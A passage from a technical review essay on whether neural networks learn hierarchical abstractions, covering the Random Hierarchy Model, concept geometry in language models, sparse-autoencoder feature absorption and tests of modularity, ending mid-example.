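To estimate how many examples are enough, one can compare a signal with noise. Take one position in the string. Getting from a given label to a group of letters at that position takes *L* choices with *m* options each, so there are *m*^*L* routes. They lead to *mv* possible groups, which means that each group is at the end of about *m*^*L*/(*mv*) routes. Because the rules are random, some groups have more routes than others. The relative size of this variation is about one over the square root of the average:

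signal ≈ 1/√(*m*^*L*/(*mv*))

This variation makes some groups more typical of a label than others. Now suppose that there are *N* training examples and *n* labels. Each combination of a label and a group turns up about *N*/(*nmv*) times, so chance variation in the sample has a relative size of

noise ≈ 1/√(*N*/(*nmv*))

The signal becomes visible when the two are equal, and *mv* cancels:

*N* ≈ *n* · *m*^*L*

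In the experiments, networks with only two layers didn't get this benefit and needed a sizeable share of all the strings the grammar could produce. Each expansion multiplies the number of strings by *m*, and a string has 1 + *s* + … + *s*^(*L*−1) expansions. If the groups are pairs and the number of labels and the vocabulary size both equal *m*, the grammar can produce *m*^(*s*^*L*) strings.

With *m* = 4, *s* = 2 and *L* = 3, the strings have eight letters from an alphabet of four, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 of them, which is roughly how many examples a shallow network needs. A deep network needs about 4³ = 64, or 256 with the factor for the four labels. These are rough scales with unknown constants in front, but the gap widens quickly. A fourth level raises the deep network's figure from 64 to 256 and the shallow network's from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion.

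Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, and gave them one more layer than the grammar had levels. The number of examples the networks needed closely followed *n* · *m*^*L*. To see whether the layers matched the hierarchy, they swapped synonyms and measured how far each layer's representation moved, relative to the distance between unrelated strings. The match was clear. The second layer and all later ones stopped reacting to swaps at the lowest level, the third and later ones stopped reacting to swaps one level up, and so on. The layers stopped reacting at the same number of examples at which the error fell.

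Depth was not enough by itself. Networks with the right architecture still needed exponentially many examples when trained in a "lazy" regime, where the internal features barely change. Deep networks also failed on strings whose rules gave no clue at the level of small groups. In the invented grammar, suppose that label 1 expands into AB, BC or CA and label 2 into AC, BA or CB. Each of A, B and C comes first once and second once for either label, so every share in the counting table becomes 1/2. The data are as hierarchical as before, but on data of this kind the networks' accuracy stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two symbols.

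### From conjecture to proof

The contrast between *m*^*L* and *m*^(*s*^*L*) was still a conjecture when Cagnetta and colleagues published their work in a journal in 2024, because it rested on simulations and a heuristic estimate. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, first released in January 2026, Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved the half about deep networks. They showed that gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network on such data with about *m*^*L* examples, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. They did not prove that shallow networks need exponentially more examples, but supported this with a heuristic argument and experiments.

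The proof assumes that the network has one layer for each level of the grammar and that its designers know *s*, so the network divides the string into the right groups from the start. It also assumes that each group of symbols has only one possible parent and occurs reasonably often, and that groups that are not synonyms differ enough in what they predict about the label.

Ren and colleagues train one layer at a time, from the bottom up, and each layer learns to predict the label from only the first group at its level. This makes every stage a standard regression problem with a single best solution. The proof doesn't cover ordinary deep learning, which trains all the layers together.

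In the proof, each layer represents a group by the probability of each label given that group, rather than by a symbol such as A, B or C. In the first invented grammar, A would become something like (2/3, 1/3), B would become (1/2, 1/2) and C would become (0, 1). The network distinguishes A from B only because their label probabilities differ. This procedure would merge two symbols with the same label probabilities, however different their roles in the grammar. So the abstractions depend on the task as well as on the hierarchy in the data.

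### Learning without labels

A diffusion model learns without labels to remove noise from its training examples, and then generates new ones by starting from pure noise. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model and checked which rules the generated strings obeyed. The models learned the lowest level of rules first, and each further level took about *m* times as many examples. Models trained on an intermediate amount of data produced strings that were correct over short stretches but wrong as a whole.

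Unlike the diffusion models, the classifiers became insensitive to synonyms at all levels at about the same number of examples. The difference comes from the distance between a group of symbols and what the network has to predict. Each rule on the path between them weakens their correlation and multiplies the number of examples needed by *m*. For a classifier, the lowest groups are furthest from the label, so its first step is the hardest. A diffusion model predicts visible symbols, which are close to the lowest groups and far from the highest ones.

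Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, worked out what happens if a network predicts its own representations instead. It starts by predicting a visible symbol from a nearby group, and groups that lead to the same prediction become one new symbol. The network then rewrites the data in terms of the new symbols and repeats the procedure. The target is always three rules away, so about *v* · *m*³ examples are enough for every level below the label. Leaving out constants and factors such as *v*, the numbers for *m* = 4 are:

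| What the network predicts | Examples needed | *L* = 3 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | *m*^*L* | 64 | 1,048,576 |
| Missing symbols | *m*^(*L*+1) | 256 | 4,194,304 |
| Its own representations | *m*³ | 64 | 64 |

Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm, assuming that the groups are about equally common and that different symbols have sufficiently different contexts. In simulations, the number of examples needed grew as *m* to the power of 3.1 for the algorithm and 2.9 for a neural network that imitates it. They also found *m*³ scaling for data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own representations of hidden parts of the input. The hierarchy in the data is the same in all three rows of the table, but how hard it is to learn depends heavily on the training objective, a factor missing from the orderly view.

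Favero and colleagues also tested their prediction about stages on natural data. After about a billion training tokens, a diffusion model for text could put words together over short stretches but couldn't produce coherent sentences. After ten billion, its text stayed coherent over longer stretches. An image model got textures right first, then parts of objects, then whole scenes.

This fits the theory but isn't very strong evidence for it. Correlations between distant words are usually weaker than those between neighbours, whether or not a tree produced the text, so any learner that picks up strong correlations first would become coherent over longer and longer distances.

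### Artificial grammars closer to language

The Random Hierarchy Model leaves out much of what makes real sentences hard to parse. Its groups are all the same size, so a network never has to locate the boundaries between them. In a real sentence such as "The complex houses students", a reader may take the first three words as a noun phrase before realising that "houses" is the verb.

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each symbol expand into either two or three others, which allows this kind of ambiguity. Its algorithm again finds groups through their correlations with the label. It first identifies valid pairs, then subtracts their contribution to find the valid triples. The algorithm predicts that the number of examples needed grows as *v*² when ambiguity is low, and as *v*⁵ in one harder setting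 with three levels. Convolutional networks matched both predictions, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, matched the one for low ambiguity.

The architecture did affect the constants. With three levels, a network with the possible group sizes built in needed far fewer examples than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell in between. No one has proved that gradient descent carries out anything like the algorithm. Every branch of these trees also has the same depth, which rules out the kind of recursion that lets clauses nest inside other clauses.

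Allen-Zhu and Li had already studied transformers trained to predict the next token in text generated by context-free grammars, in which a symbol's possible expansions don't depend on its surroundings. As Parley and colleagues recount, the trained transformers approximated the inside algorithm, a classic parsing method that computes which symbols could have produced each short stretch of text, and with what probability, then combines these results for longer stretches. On the string xxyz from the first invented grammar, the algorithm would find that xx and yz can both come from A, and then that AA can come from label 1. This suggests that a trained network can represent the hierarchy and also compute with it, but it doesn't explain how the network learns to do so.

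Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, tried to link hierarchy in the data to three things that researchers often find inside language models:

- Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it.
- Function vectors are patterns of activity that summarise a task from examples in the prompt. Adding one to the model's activity elsewhere can make it do that task.
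- The Hydra effect is a form of self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has ablated.

They first trained small transformers on sequences with a two-level hidden structure. One hidden variable applied to the whole sequence and influenced another in each segment, and certain tokens depended on both. A flat version of the data had similar surface statistics but no variable for the whole sequence. All three phenomena were much stronger with the hierarchical data, with standardised effect sizes from 1.8 to 4.5. The exception was the Hydra effect for whole layers instead of single components, where the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

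Rohweder and colleagues then trained larger models on either text from an artificial grammar or text in which each token depended only on the few before it. By about 4,000 training steps, the model trained on the grammar had learned which next tokens were grammatical. Induction heads appeared abruptly at around 6,000 steps, and function vectors became much stronger from about the same point. The model trained on the other text developed none of these three phenomena.

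A structural probe, which estimates the grammatical tree from distances between representations, eventually recovered about 90% of the tree's links in layers 5 to 10. Its accuracy rose quickly only after substantial training. The paper relies mainly on its comparison of hierarchical and flat data, and the timing of this rise is weaker evidence that the three phenomena arise when the model's representations come to mirror the tree.

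The paper concludes that hierarchy is necessary for the three phenomena. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the flat data lacked useful distant context as well as hierarchy. In the small experiment, earlier segments didn't help predict later ones. But the grammar-generated documents each had their own word frequencies, so earlier text helped predict later text even apart from the tree. A better control would give each sequence one hidden variable that affects every token directly, without intermediate levels. If induction heads appeared there too, the cause would be shared information across the sequence, and hierarchy would be only one way of providing it.

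### From efficient learning to an explanation

A proponent of the orderly view could argue that hierarchy explains how networks form abstractions, because natural data are hierarchical and deep networks learn hierarchical data from surprisingly few examples by building representations that match the hierarchy.

The claim about deep networks is well supported for the Random Hierarchy Model, but the conclusion is not. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between small groups and labels, the networks learned almost nothing, even though the hierarchy was still there. Claims about how abstractions form need this sort of training experiment, and this one shows that hierarchy in the data is not sufficient, even with a suitable architecture.

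A single abstraction also does not seem to require a hierarchy. The two-layer network whose input is one group of letters learns to treat synonyms alike because they occur equally often with any given label. Favero and colleagues compare the process in diffusion models to word2vec, a shallow network that gives words similar representations if they appear near similar words. In both cases the abstraction comes from shared statistics, and a flat list of synonyms could produce these just as a hierarchy does.

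Hierarchy does explain why the process can repeat. Once the network has a state for A, later layers can treat A as a symbol and find groups that contain it, using a manageable amount of data. Without intermediate symbols, learning an abstraction over eight letters could require seeing a large share of the 65,536 possible strings. A defender of the orderly view could fairly say that this is the interesting part, since the question was about patterns of patterns, not single patterns. That seems right for abstractions made of other abstractions, as long as the data provide clues at every level.

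Hierarchy can also produce abstractions that seem unrelated to it. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, spread out the informative symbols in the Random Hierarchy Model so that small shifts in their position didn't change the label. Networks learned to ignore these shifts at exactly the point where they learned the hierarchical representation. A researcher who measured only the insensitivity to shifts would find that it correlated with good performance, and might mistake it for the cause.

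### How hierarchical natural data are

Language is the best candidate for natural data with a hierarchy of parts, and a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues provides direct evidence that people and language models both use this hierarchy. The study, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, asked 372 people and several language models to work out from one example which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to delete whole constituents, the phrases that form units in a grammatical tree, rather than other strings of words.

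But in 2026, Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen reported evidence that people also represent word sequences that aren't constituents in a syntax tree ("in the middle of the" would be an example). SciTechDaily quotes Christiansen as saying that flatter structure might be enough to account for how people use language in general. That claim is much stronger than the finding, which is compatible with people using both flat and hierarchical structure.

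For images, the evidence is less direct. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, they estimated that a network would need roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they did not measure the number of levels or synonyms, and other values would give very different estimates. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes a more specific test. A theory based on hierarchical data predicted an abrupt transition during generation in diffusion models, and experiments found it with both images and text. An abrupt transition is harder to explain without a hierarchy than a gradual increase in coherence would be.

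Networks may build less of a hierarchy when the data don't require one. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied most on colour, and that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than networks for ordinary photographs did. Colour and texture are often visible in a small patch, so the network has less to combine. Ordinary photographs contain objects with nested parts, but the basic ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy when the researchers cut each photograph into nine large pieces and shuffled them. A network may therefore learn only the levels of a hierarchy that its task requires, even if the data contain more.

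## Hierarchy of kinds: how general and specific concepts are arranged

A bird is a kind of animal, which is a different relation from a wing being part of a bird. If a network arranged its concepts by kind, it could learn something about animals once and apply it to birds, fish and mammals. Most research on this examines how language models' vectors for general concepts relate to their vectors for specific ones.

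### A general concept plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the vector for a specific concept should equal the vector for its general concept plus a refinement at right angles to it. In an invented example, animal is (2, 0, 0), bird is (2, 1, 0) and mammal is (2, 0, 1). The step from animal to bird is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector because their dot product is zero. Bird and mammal have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal component.

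The argument concerns the last step of a language model, after the model has turned the text so far into a single vector. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of this vector with the token's stored vector, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. Adding a vector **v** to the text's vector changes the log odds of one token over another by **v** · (**g**₁ − **g**₀), where **g**₁ is the first token's stored vector and **g**₀ is the second's.

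If **v** represents "animal" and nothing else, adding it should make animals more likely relative to plants without changing the odds between "dog" and "eagle". So **v** · **g** has to be the same for "dog", "eagle" and every other animal. The step from animal to bird contrasts birds with other animals, and **v** must not affect that contrast, so **v** is at right angles to that step.

The proof assumes that such perfect vectors exist. It also needs a particular way of measuring angles, which Park and colleagues approximated by whitening the stored vectors (shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction). Whitening doesn't change the model's predictions as long as the text vectors get the opposite rescaling, but it does change the angles, and the pattern disappeared without it.

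### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words under increasingly general headings. Park and colleagues took the 593 noun headings and 364 verb headings that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B. For each heading, they used 70% of the words to find a vector on which those words had high and similar values. They scaled it so that a word under the heading should score 1 and any other word 0. The held-out 30% scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers randomly reassigned the model's stored word vectors to different words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

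The step from a general concept to a more specific one was also nearly at right angles to the general concept, as predicted. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Llama 3 8B.

Park and colleagues then added the vector for a contrast between two general categories and measured how the log odds changed, both for that contrast and for a more specific one:

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | More specific contrast | Change |
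|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 | Crystal to food | 0.4 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 | Athlete to player | −0.2 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the specific contrasts had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5 across pairs of words, so many individual pairs did shift. This intervention provides little evidence about whether the model uses the hierarchy, because it is in effect another measurement of the geometry of the stored vectors. The last step consists of dot products, so the change is the same whatever the text, and one can calculate it from those vectors without running the model.

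### Right angles from random categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports the same patterns where they should be meaningless. Words for joy appeared at right angles to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar plots, and so did untrained stored vectors. The critique attributes the patterns to whitening and the large number of dimensions, which together make almost all vectors nearly perpendicular.

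High dimensions alone can't explain the result for general and specific concepts. If two random vectors **a** and **b** are equally long and at right angles, the vector from **a** to **b** has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with **a**, not 0. When Park and colleagues gave each concept a randomly chosen parent, the cosine was similarly far from zero.

The more serious problem is that every word under "bird" is also under "animal". If two vectors have the same length and their average represents the general concept, the step from the average to either vector is exactly at right angles to the average. This is true for related words, such as "robin" and "trout", and for unrelated ones, such as "toaster" and "penguin". Park and colleagues recognised this problem and showed that random vectors produce the same result in larger categories.

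They solved this by picking the 70% of words separately for each heading, so that some of the words used for "bird" were missing from the sample for "animal". A rough calculation gives an expected cosine of about −0.19 for random vectors when the general category is three times as large as the specific one. The shuffled vectors moved clearly away from zero, while the real ones stayed close to it. This difference is meaningful because chance alone would typically produce a cosine of about 0.02 in either direction in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

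The critique's experiments don't address this control, which is the best evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. The control shows that words of one kind resemble each other enough for one sample to stand in for another. This property is weaker than a hierarchy with exact right angles, and easier to explain.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

An older theory explains how a network could come to separate kinds. In 2004 Rogers and McClelland reported that a network learning the properties of living things first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order for a linear network with two layers of weights. The network's input identifies an item, and its output lists the item's properties.

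For example, a canary and a salmon can both move, and an oak and a rose both have roots. Each also has a property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The table of items and properties breaks down into separate distinctions, each with a strength *s* (a singular value) that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The strength is √3, or about 1.73, for animals against plants and 1 for canary against salmon. Starting from a small value ε, the network learns a distinction in a time of about

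*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate. A network with only one layer of weights needs *t* = τ ln(*s*/ε), so the strength hardly matters. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

| Layers of weights | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| One | 7.5 | 6.9 |

Having two layers matters because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. A distinction that has started to grow therefore grows faster, and strong distinctions outpace weaker ones, as shape did in the abstraction-score model of Yang and colleagues.

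The theory also predicts a temporary mistake. Once the two-layer network has learned to separate animals from plants, but not yet canaries from salmon, it treats both animals as average animals. Its output for "a salmon can fly" rises to about one half before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compared this mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones, and proved that the one-layer network never makes this kind of mistake.

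If the members of a broad category are different enough from each other, the distinction between them is stronger than the broad one, and the network learns it first. Saxe and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why people find it easier to name something a "bird" than an "animal" or a "robin".

The same equations apply to data arranged in separate clusters, rings, grids or a single order, and in each case the network's representations take on that structure. The learning rule picks up the strongest correlations first. When the data form a tree, these match the upper branches, but the rule itself does not favour trees.

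### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

A language model isn't given an organized list of properties, but ordinary language may contain enough of the same structure. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* reports that three kinds of network, each trained on more than five million words of speech to children, all learned complex semantic relationships among 720 test words.

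Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, identified a feature of text that could explain the hierarchical geometry. Words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often, even after allowing for how common each word is. Embeddings like those of word2vec depend on these co-occurrence counts, so one can calculate the geometry from them.

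A small case shows how. Suppose that a tree first splits into animals and plants, and then into bird and fish on one side and flower and tree on the other. Let the similarity between two words be *q* to the power of the number of branches between them, with *q* = 0.5. Bird and fish are two branches apart, so their similarity is 0.25. Bird and flower are four apart, so theirs is 0.0625:

| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
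|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Fish | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Flower | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of four numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here they are:

| Pattern | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Eigenvalue |
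|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.0625 = 1.375 |
| Animal or plant | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.0625 = 1.125 |
| Bird or fish | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Flower or tree | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |

Each pattern provides one dimension of the embedding, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the four words' squared coordinates along that dimension. A two-dimensional embedding would keep the common pattern and the broad split and lose both fine splits. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine splits for any *q* between 0 and 1, because bird is more similar to fish than to flower.

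Park and colleagues' geometry also appears here. The average of the bird and fish vectors contains the first two patterns and can serve as the vector for animal. Its squared length is 0.625. The step from there to bird lies entirely along the bird-or-fish pattern, at right angles to the animal vector, and has a squared length of 0.375. The two squared lengths add up to the bird vector's squared length of 1. The calculation doesn't assume a model that needs to change "bird" without changing "animal".

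Nava and Wyart proved a general version for trees in which the general words, such as "animal", are also in the vocabulary. If similarity is positive and falls steadily with distance, the strongest pattern varies only with a word's depth in the tree. The patterns for the main splits follow in order of strength, from broad to fine. Saxe and colleagues' ordering is instead based on when the splits are learned.

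### The tests on word2vec and Gemma

To check the assumption, Nava and Wyart counted how often words occurred within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. Their measure of similarity is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. On average, it fell roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the distance in the tree, so each extra branch multiplies the similarity by about 0.29. With *q* = 0.29, the eigenvalues in the four-word example would be 1.10, 1.07 and 0.92. Their order would stay the same, but the gap between broad and fine would be smaller.

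They then built 2,048-dimensional word2vec-style vectors from the counts and compared both these and Gemma 2B's stored vectors with the theory. They removed words whose meaning was too ambiguous, which left a vocabulary of 11,735 words. They drew up to 5,000 trees from this vocabulary for each of 21 starting words. Each tree had 15 words, with two branches at every split. Their score measures how much the strongest *k* patterns in the vectors overlap with the strongest *k* predicted ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages *k*/15 for random patterns.

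Both sets of vectors scored well above versions with shuffled words. They also scored higher than a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors and only shuffled their positions in the tree. With trees of seven words, most of the 144 possible starting words still beat the stricter control. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, but still better than the controls.

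Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors calculated only from distances in the tree and the fitted curve. The steps from general to specific concepts were again at close to right angles, though the angles varied more than in Gemma. This shows that the right angles don't require a language model, but the artificial vectors had the WordNet tree built into them. The same test on the word2vec-style vectors, which come from the actual counts, would be more convincing.

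They concluded that the geometry need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchy. That seems right, and it removes much of the reason to treat the right angles as a sign that the model has organised its concepts. They also made the stronger claim that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it", which goes beyond the evidence for Gemma. Gemma learned by predicting text, which rewards it both for matching how often words occur together and for keeping the odds between "dog" and "eagle" steady when only "animal" becomes more likely. Comparing vectors after training can't separate these two influences.

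### Categories in the middle layers

Stored vectors also can't represent Babe Ruth, because his name takes up several tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied such names in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the cases that a model answered correctly.

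To complete a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", a model has to get from its representation of Osaka to one of Japan. Sakata and colleagues approximated this computation with a linear map, **Ws** + **b**, where **s** is the representation of Osaka. They fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Running a map backwards from Japan gave a direction for "part of Japan" among the representations of cities. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

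They measured how often the directions identified the right category, and how often an intervention could change the model's answer. For the intervention, they subtracted "part of France" from the representation of Paris, added "part of Germany", and counted a success if Germany became more probable than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Domain | Category identified | Answer changed |
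|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

The intervention is better evidence that the model uses the representation than Park and colleagues' because it edits the representation at every layer and lets the model compute the answer. But its effect varies. On a set of examples that all four models had answered correctly, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified the categories of 80% of the organisms, but editing along them changed only 12% of the answers. This is another case of information that is easy to read but has little effect when edited, at least along a single direction.

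Directions from one domain often identified categories in another, but interventions with them were much less successful, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. So the model doesn't seem to use the same set of directions to represent "is a kind of" for both places and people.

Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains share a similar shape. They compared the clouds of category directions with a method that detects features such as clusters and loops without matching individual points. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. However, the category directions had gone through the fitted maps and the averaging, while the nouns came straight from the model, so some of the similarity could come from this processing. Repeating the procedure with randomly assigned categories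 would be a fairer control.

Even a successful intervention shows only that the model uses a category, not the hierarchy. Osaka's representation could contain Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia as three separate facts. The maps were sometimes inconsistent, placing the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, and classifying dolphins as both cetaceans and fish. These may be errors in the maps rather than in the model. A better test would edit Osaka's representation to change its country from Japan to France, then ask the model for its continent. If the model answered "Europe", it would be using the link between country and continent.

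### How a tool can hide the general concept

Other researchers look for concepts without choosing them in advance. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations accurately and for using few latents at a time, in the hope that each latent will correspond to one concept.

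This second reward causes trouble when one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Let **a** be a direction of length 1 for Asia and **i** a refinement for India, also of length 1 and at right angles to it, so that the model represents India as **a** + **i**. The autoencoder can reconstruct this exactly in two ways:

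| Latents active for India | Number active | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, and the refinement for India | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One latent that points along **a** + **i** | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Using the single latent gives a lower sparsity penalty by either measure, so training favours it. The Asia latent still activates for Japan and Vietnam but not for India. This is called feature absorption because the India latent has absorbed the direction for Asia. A researcher who looked only at the Asia latent might conclude that the model doesn't treat India as part of Asia, although a linear probe could still detect "Asia" in the activations.

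*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrated absorption with artificial data, where the true features are known. A specific feature occurred 5% of the time, and only when a more general one was present. The autoencoder's latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one appeared, and its latent for the specific feature combined both. The paper also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so better training wouldn't remove it.

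Real models have the same gaps. *SAEBench* (2025) describes how a latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. To detect absorption, researchers look for words where the main latents fail but a probe for the first letter succeeds, then check whether another active latent points in the probe's direction.

Park and colleagues suggested building dictionaries from general concepts and their refinements, because the full vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap heavily. The India example shows why an ordinary sparse autoencoder tends not to find such a dictionary, even if the model's representations have exactly the geometry that Park and colleagues describe.

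Some newer methods are designed to find hierarchy. A 2025 method by Costa and colleagues, cited by Sakata and colleagues, extracts sparse features through matching pursuit, which finds the dictionary direction that best matches an activation, subtracts it and repeats the search on the remainder. If the dictionary contains directions for Asia and for the refinement for India, subtracting one leaves the other to be found. In 2026 Nguyen, Ding and Vidal combined hierarchical concept embeddings with a pursuit method to make image classification easier to interpret. Such methods may recover general concepts that absorption hides, but they are also more likely to report a hierarchy because they are designed for one. As with tree-fitting algorithms, it is therefore useful to compare their results with those from shuffled data.

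### Present, used or explanatory

There is good evidence that the stored vectors of language models contain at least an approximate hierarchy of kinds. There is also reasonably good evidence that some models use individual categories internally in some domains, but none of these studies has shown that models use the links between levels.

The evidence doesn't show that hierarchical organisation explains why the abstractions form. Co-occurrence is enough to explain them in word2vec-style vectors. It may also be enough for Gemma's stored vectors, but testing that would take a training experiment. One could train a model on artificial text that states the usual facts about kinds ("a robin is a bird") but mentions robins alongside trout more often than alongside sparrows. If the model grouped robins with trout, co-occurrence would be the better explanation. If it still grouped them with sparrows,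 an explanation closer to hierarchical organisation would be needed.

Robins and sparrows may well appear together in ordinary text because both are birds, so a network's hierarchy of concepts could come from its data. But in Saxe and colleagues' theory, the network learns rings and grids in the same way as it learns hierarchies. A hierarchy in the data would therefore explain how the concepts are arranged, but not why the network forms concepts at all.

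## Modularity: whether separate functions have separate machinery

Some people with brain damage can still recognise objects but not faces. In 1997 Moscovitch and colleagues described a person who recognised faces normally but not objects. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities depend on separable parts of the brain. The first kind of case alone could mean only that faces are harder to recognise and so suffer first from any damage, but the second case rules this out.

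A double dissociation is also the most direct test of modularity in a neural network, with ablation in place of brain damage. Suppose the colour sorter gets a second output, which reads shape from unit 2. Zeroing unit 1 makes the colour answers wrong and leaves the shape answers unchanged, and zeroing unit 2 does the reverse. The network is therefore modular for colour and shape. It might not be modular for another pair of functions, so any claim about modularity has to specify the functions.

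### Selectivity, sparsity and clusters

Researchers often measure selectivity or sparsity instead, because they are easier to measure. A unit is selective if it responds more to one function than to another. In the original sorter, unit 2 was perfectly selective for shape, but zeroing it changed none of the answers, so selectivity doesn't show that anything depends on the unit. A network is sparse if it has few non-zero weights, or few active units at a time, but it could still use the same few for every task.

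Weights are clustered if the units in a group have strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the network. One can measure clustering from the wiring alone, but the groups needn't have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, varied the amount of clustering in simple networks and found that the groups specialised only when clustering was extreme.

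Between 2020 and 2023, several groups looked for modules in networks' weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trained masks to pick out the weights behind a particular function, and Filan and colleagues measured how strongly the weights of trained networks cluster. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) combined an analysis of the connections with pruning, which deletes weights that a network can do without. Later work confirmed that divisions in a network's wiring don't always match divisions in its function. In 2025 Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that encouraged clustering. The networks formed clusters, but *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) reports that these were not reliably more specialised than groups in ordinary networks.

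### Why mixed neurons seem to rule out modules

Most individual neurons in language models have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of properties rather than specialising in one function. Both units of the colour sorter had mixed selectivity after the 45-degree rotation. A researcher who tested only single units would conclude that the rotated network has no modules, but removing the right direction across both units still erases colour and spares shape.

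Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is a more serious obstacle. With two units, three features can point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present at a time, the network can identify it by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction, which is 1 for the right feature and −0.5 for the others. Zeroing unit 1 removes the first feature but also weakens the signals for the second and third from 1 to 0.75. No linear map can prevent this kind of damage, because three features can't each have their own coordinate in two dimensions.

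Broad functions could still be separate even if the features within each one overlap. A network with four units might pack three grammar features into two dimensions and three meaning features into the other two. Removing one grammar feature would damage the other grammar features, but removing both grammar dimensions would leave meaning intact. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for individual features, but to test for modularity they need to check whether whole groups of features are separable.

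### Three levels of separation

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines three levels of modularity. The strictest requires two functions to depend on different neurons. The next requires only that some rotation of the representation space gives each function its own set of coordinates. The loosest allows any invertible linear map, which can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it. A network that meets a stricter level also meets the looser ones.

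For an example that needs a linear map, let unit 1 hold the sum of colour and shape, and unit 2 hold shape alone:

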